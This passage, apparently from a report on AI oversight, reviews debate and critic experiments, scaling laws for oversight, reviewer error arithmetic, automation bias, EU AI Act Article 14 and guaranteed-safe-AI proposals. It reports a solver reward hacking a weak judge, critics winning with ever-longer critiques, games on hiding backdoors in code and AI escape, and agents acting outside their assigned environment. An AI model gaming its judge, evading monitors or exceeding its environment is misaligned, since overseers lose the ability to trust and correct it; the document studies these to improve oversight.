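The improvement for single judges is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), but the evidence that debate beats a single adviser is weaker. The final scores correspond to 53 of 92 people and 39 of 80, a difference of about 1.2 standard errors. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards. The gain for groups came from votes that Carro and colleagues calculated by combining individual answers from the same experiments.

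Judges who were more confident were right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judges were right after reading a debate, compared with 75% of the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An organisation could accept only confident verdicts and refer the other cases elsewhere, a form of deferral, but a quarter of the verdicts it accepted would still be wrong.

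Carro and colleagues also used AI models weaker than the debaters as judges. Before seeing a debate, GPT-5.2 answered 85% of the same questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash answered 93%. People who had read a debate were much less accurate than a model answering alone. They would do better to follow that model if they had good reason to trust it, but debate is meant for cases where they don't.

Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. These mixed results matter because developers would like to use AI judges where human judges are too slow or expensive.

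### When a critic helps a weaker AI judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict whether debate will help. One copy of a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Unlike the debaters in Carro's experiment, neither copy had to defend a position it had not chosen. In the comparison condition, the first copy argued for its answer without a critic.

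The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone and how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1. Macro-F1 ranges from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

| Task | Strong model and judge | Solved alone, strong model | Solved alone, judge | Gain from critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
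| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The gain in the first row falls to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and judges often reported the critic's opinion without testing it. This explanation is still a hypothesis because there are only five pairs. The strong model's lead at solving problems does not explain the pattern, since in the first two rows only the pair with the smaller lead benefited.

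Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers, reducing the share they accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. For example, it could name an input on which a program failed, and the judge could then test that input. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Argument may matter more when the judge's verdicts shape the strong model's training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems. A weaker model, kept fixed throughout training, judged which solutions earned a reward. Without a critic, the stronger model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model also play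 a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without. Training on the known answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems, which shows that a judge can help to train a solver better than itself. The gain depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured longer critiques. The limit solved this problem, but it can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

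### How success changes with the skill gap

A judge that does well today may fail once its advisers improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how quickly success declines. They had language models of different strengths play four games between a guard, which tries to catch or resist deception, and an opponent. From the results, they gave each model one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent. As in chess, the difference between the guard's rating and its opponent's predicts the guard's chance of winning.

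They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They modeled skill at a game as staying flat until general ability reaches some minimum, then rising in a straight line until further ability no longer helps.

The slopes of these lines differ between games. In debate, where the judge is the guard, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained no advantage over them. In a game about finding hidden flaws in code, general ability helped the opponent more than the guard, mainly because stronger opponents more often produced flaws that worked. Those flaws were no harder to detect.

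Engels and colleagues also studied a chain of guards, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill as both guard and opponent, and that a guard wins half its games against an opponent 400 points more able. With one intermediate model, each guard faces an opponent 200 points more able and wins 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 0.76² ≈ 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, it succeeds 52% of the time. If the game instead favours neither side at equal ability, a direct check across the 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, and adding one intermediate model lowers that to 6%.

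The table gives their estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a disguised player through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Detect a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

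The four figures are not directly comparable. A judge who tossed a coin would score 50% in Debate, while a random player would almost never win the other games, so Debate's apparent lead is partly a result of its higher baseline. In all four games, the estimates generally fall as the gap widens.

The figures also depend on strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues assume the straight lines continue without flattening and treat the steps of a chain as independent, although a mistake by one guard could make the next one less reliable. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which style of answer people like. The opponents were instructed to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do it better. Researchers can now test the straight lines by having the 2025 models act as guards against models released since then and comparing the results with the predictions.

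## Who sets the goal, checks the work and can stop the system

The judges in the debate and prover-verifier experiments could only accept or reject an answer. Researchers chose the questions, paid for the computing and decided what counted as correct. Outside an experiment, these powers can belong to different people, and some may pass to the machine.

### Five powers

| Power | What its holder decides | What it takes to use it |
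|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | What counts as success | Knowing the goal well enough to state it exactly |
| Choosing tasks | Which problems the system works on | A view of which problems matter |
| Spending resources | How much computing, money and time it gets | Control of the budget |
| Accepting results | Whether anyone acts on an output | A way to tell good outputs from bad ones |
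| Stopping the system | Whether it keeps running | Noticing trouble in time, and a switch that works |

In the sphere-packing project, Hariharan's team had the authority to write the specification and accept the result, but Math, Inc. chose the task and paid for the run. The mathematicians learned of the run only after the proof was complete, so they couldn't stop it. Even a correct proof could not make up for the run taking over work they had set aside for a student's thesis.

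A person can also hold a power on paper without being able to use it. The beginner in the second Deception Chess game had the final say over every move, but he couldn't follow the lines his advisers gave him and lost his queen. People can also lack the time to check the work. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came to about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. Mathematicians could accept it so quickly only because Lean's kernel had checked the steps. Incentives can weaken oversight too, since an employee who has to justify every rejection, but never an acceptance, has a reason to accept.

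### Looking for one error in a thousand

Suppose a machine makes one error in every 1,000 outputs. A reviewer checks all of them, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the average result is:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct outputs | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,075 | 94,925 | 100,000 |

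The chance that a flagged output is really wrong is

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.8}{0.001 \times 0.8 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of the alarms are false, because there are so many more correct outputs to be mistaken about.

A reviewer who checks 500 outputs a day, roughly one a minute, would need 200 working days to check all 100,000. They would raise about 25 alarms a day but catch a real error only once every two and a half days, so they might naturally start to doubt their own alarms. A reviewer who passed every output unread would be right 99.9% of the time.

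Catching more errors would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. If the reviewer caught all 100 errors, that share would rise only to 2.0%, whereas cutting the false alarms from 5% to 0.1% of correct outputs would raise it to 44%. An alarm is also less likely to be real when the machine makes fewer errors. If the machine made one error in 100 outputs instead of one in 1,000, about 14% of the alarms would be real.

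The value of the review depends on what happens to flagged outputs. If the reviewer replaces them with their own answers, those answers must be right more than 98.4% of the time to reduce errors, because 98.4% of the flagged outputs were already right. If flagged outputs instead go to a slower, more reliable check, the review reduces the number that need it from 100,000 to 5,075. If the organisation discards flagged outputs, errors among the rest fall to about one in 4,750, but 4,995 good outputs are lost. Leaving aside the reviewer's salary, discarding them is worthwhile if an error does more than 62 times as much harm as a lost output (4,995/80), which many people would accept for drug doses but few would for film recommendations.

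### Automation bias and too much to read

The example assumes that the reviewer's attention never varies. Real reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey used studies from aviation, medicine and the military to explain over-reliance as a problem of how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when under mental load. The 2026 paper adds that language models present their advice with fluent explanations, which make the advice more credible.

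A human-AI team can do well despite automation bias. In the colorectal study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians sometimes dropped a right diagnosis for the machine's wrong one, but they corrected their own mistakes more often, and the team outperformed both the clinicians and the machine alone. A willingness to defer can therefore help a team whose members are about equally accurate.

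Deference is harder to judge when the reviewer's machine is right 999 times in 1,000. Deferring is then nearly always correct, so experience gives the reviewer little reason to stop. *Confirmation bias* examined this situation in two studies where human judges saw the output of an AI known to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It calls giving such judges meaningful help a non-trivial problem.

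Reviewers also have more to read. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. One of her examples is a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt without help. Estimates of how long a human engineer would take ranged from two to 17 weeks. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, checking the program takes 80 hours, or two working weeks, which is as long as the lowest estimate for writing it by hand.

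Ammann's programme builds verification tools, so she has an interest in the problem being large. She also doesn't measure how fast people review. But mathematics has run into the same limit, as the Equational Theories Project had too few reviewers early on even though Lean checked the proofs.

### Blame, legitimacy and the power to stop

Critics say that if a reviewer cannot realistically catch the errors, the review mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, cites Elish's work on "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. The reviewer in the example would sign off on 20 errors.

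A nominal check can also make others less careful. A specialist interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it. A developer might then release a system it would otherwise have tested further.

Defenders of oversight can reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. Someone whom a program has refused a job or a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their objection and answer for the decision, even if the program makes fewer mistakes. Other choices, such as how much risk to accept, have no right answer that a machine could be better at finding. Ammann argues that such choices are legitimate only if the people they affect have had a proper say. But this defence works only if the overseer can change the outcome, and a person who signs 500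 decisions a day doesn't give applicants a real hearing.

The power to stop a system is less affected by this arithmetic, because a reviewer who is poor at judging single outputs can still notice that the whole system has failed. In normal operation, the reviewer in the example flags about 51 of every 1,000 outputs. Suppose a faulty update raises the machine's error rate to one in ten. The reviewer then flags 80 of the 100 errors and 45 of the 900 correct outputs, 125 in all. Alarms more than double within two days' work, far beyond normal variation, so the organisation can shut the system down without knowing which alarms are real. To do this, it needs to count the alarms and give somebody the authority to act on the count. The method also fails if the reviewer can't detect the new kind of error.

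### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for certain AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act covers those that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this job must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

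- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities are part of the power to accept results and the power to stop the system. The article gives overseers no say over the specification or the budget, and it doesn't require anyone to show that the overseers catch errors.

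When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate under the law. With the error rates in the earlier example, two independent reviewers who could each block an output would catch 96 of the 100 errors instead of 80, but would also block about 9,740 correct outputs instead of 4,995. If both reviewers trusted the machine too much for the same reasons, the second would catch fewer additional errors.

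The duties do not apply yet. A change to the law in July 2026 postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act must comply from 2 December 2027, and those in products covered by Annex I from 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that Annex III covers uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement, access to essential services and the courts, while Annex I covers products that already have EU safety rules. A chess engine or a program that proves theorems would not normally fall into either group.

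Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers and does too little about how design and context cause automation bias. They also expect the duty to make overseers aware of this bias to be hard to enforce. Context matters for the reviewer with 500 outputs a day, because the employer sets the workload and knowing about automation bias does not give the reviewer more time. The July amendment also weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they must support staff in learning about it.

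A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, objects that there is no evidence that the oversight in Article 14 works. Nobody can test the article before it applies, but the clinical studies already show that giving people the power to override does not ensure that they use it well. Authorities could collect better evidence by inserting known errors into the outputs and recording how many the overseers catch and how many correct outputs they reject.

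Public bodies can also stop AI systems. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, puts the EU's AI Office in charge of many systems made by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, and provides for decisions to restrict, withdraw or recall them. This process is much slower than pressing a stop button, but it doesn't depend on an employee at a screen noticing a problem.

### Guaranteed safe AI

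People could demand a proof that no output of a system will cause a certain kind of harm, instead of checking outputs one at a time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either always or with at least a stated probability. Other people can check the certificate by machine, as they can a proof in Lean.

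Suppose a warehouse robot must stop before anyone gets closer than 1 metre. In the world model, people move at no more than 2 metres per second and the robot at no more than 1, the robot can stop within half a second, and its sensors always detect a person 2.5 metres away. If the robot brakes as soon as it detects someone, the gap can shrink by at most (2 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.5 metres before it stops. That leaves at least 1 metre, so the robot meets the specification. The proof covers every human movement up to the speed limit, so it doesn't need to predict where anyone will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour this way.

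They argue that tests cannot give this kind of assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. KataGo's weakness against rings also supports this argument, because it went unnoticed through years of play.

The proposal moves people's work to the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Level 1 relies on a pool of people judging safety by intuition, and level 3 uses hand-written rules for a few limited properties, like the robot's. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people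 disagree about what harm is. The specification also has to set an acceptable level of risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues say society should ideally decide by collective deliberation.

### The world is not a formal system

Someone running at 4 metres per second can close (4 + 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 metres while the robot brakes, and collide with it. The proof is valid but relies on a wrong world model. This can't happen in chess, because its rules make up the whole game. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the proposal only moves the problem, since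 somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather see people work directly on the specific threats that concern them.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification for *n* steps within the model will do so in reality with probability at least

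$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The guarantee remains valid but soon becomes too weak to be useful, and someone still has to justify the value of ε.

They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. Even if an AI had an accurate model, people might be unable to read it.

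Their best reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and writing a world model at least makes them explicit. If the model assumes that nobody runs in the warehouse, an inspector can ask whether that is true. Ordinary testing may not reveal the same assumption if nobody runs during the tests. This is a good reason to write world models, but a certificate is still only as trustworthy as its assumptions.

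An AI system may act outside the task it is given, a possibility that is easy to overlook. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August 2026 that agents in a scored evaluation had acted outside their assigned environment the previous month. A proof about an agent's behaviour inside the formal boundary of its task would not cover such actions.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that a system that is both safe and trusted cannot match people on every task. The paper calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. The proof is related to Turing's argument about programs that inspect themselves. To illustrate, suppose a program asks the system, "Will I ever print the word *stop*?" and prints the word only if the answer is no. Either answer would be false, so a safe system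 must give no answer. A person who trusts the system can work this out and correctly conclude that the program will never print the word, which the system cannot say. A weaker human beats a stronger machine on this task, but this has little practical weight. The paper notes that real systems can rely on less strict ideas of safety and trust.

### The British programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Ammann directs it, as Dalrymple did before her, and both helped write the 2024 proposal. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in mid-2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an action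 through once it has proof that the action is safe.

The plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to write formal models and proofs, because he expected ordinary commercial AI to be able to do this soon. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for that work into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models. According to Ammann, by May 2026 timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient.

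Its first target is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Proofs of that kind used to become very laborious as systems grew, and ARIA hopes AI can do most of the work. ARIA was still inviting applications in August 2026, though it expected to fund only a few more projects. ARIA's programme ends in 2027.

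The move towards software partly supports the critics, since a program behaves much more like a formal system than a hospital or an economy does. But neither Dalrymple nor Ammann says the move was made because the world is hard to model, and energy grids and medical devices are still listed as later applications. Ammann also accepts that as machines take over the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. The stakes are higher than in Lean, where a formal statement that doesn't match what was intended wastes a proof, because the same mistake in a safety specification could hurt someone. Part of the programme therefore develops ways to show auditors a specification's edge cases and hidden assumptions.

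### Who answers for an AI-written proof

Publishing has a simpler rule about responsibility. In a 2023 position statement, the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Authors who use one must disclose how they used it, and they are responsible for the whole paper, including the parts the AI produced. Under this rule, Will Brian can publish an AI's solution to his and Larson's conjecture as long as he discloses where it came from and takes responsibility for it.

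An author's responsibility for a proof depends on how the proof was checked. If it is in Lean, the kernel checks the steps, but the author is still responsible for whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether earlier work is credited, and whether the accompanying paper describes the same argument as the code. In the case of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, the paper describes a different argument from the code. Without a Lean proof, the author also has to vouch for every step, which is difficult for someone who did not find the argument and may not fully understand it.

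OpenAI took responsibility as a company for its August results and promised to correct errors in its October manuscripts. A company can withdraw a paper, but a reader who is stuck on a step needs someone who understands it, and for many of the manuscripts there may have been no such person when they appeared. The journals' rule assumes that authors have at least read their own papers and gives little guidance on hundreds of papers released at once outside any journal.

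Disclosure is also hard to enforce, because a proof that an AI found and a person rewrote can look like any other. Authors who don't disclose AI use may even benefit, since the profession rewards proving theorems. A referee learns little from a bare statement that the authors used AI, and would learn more from being told who had the main idea and which parts of the proof nobody has read.
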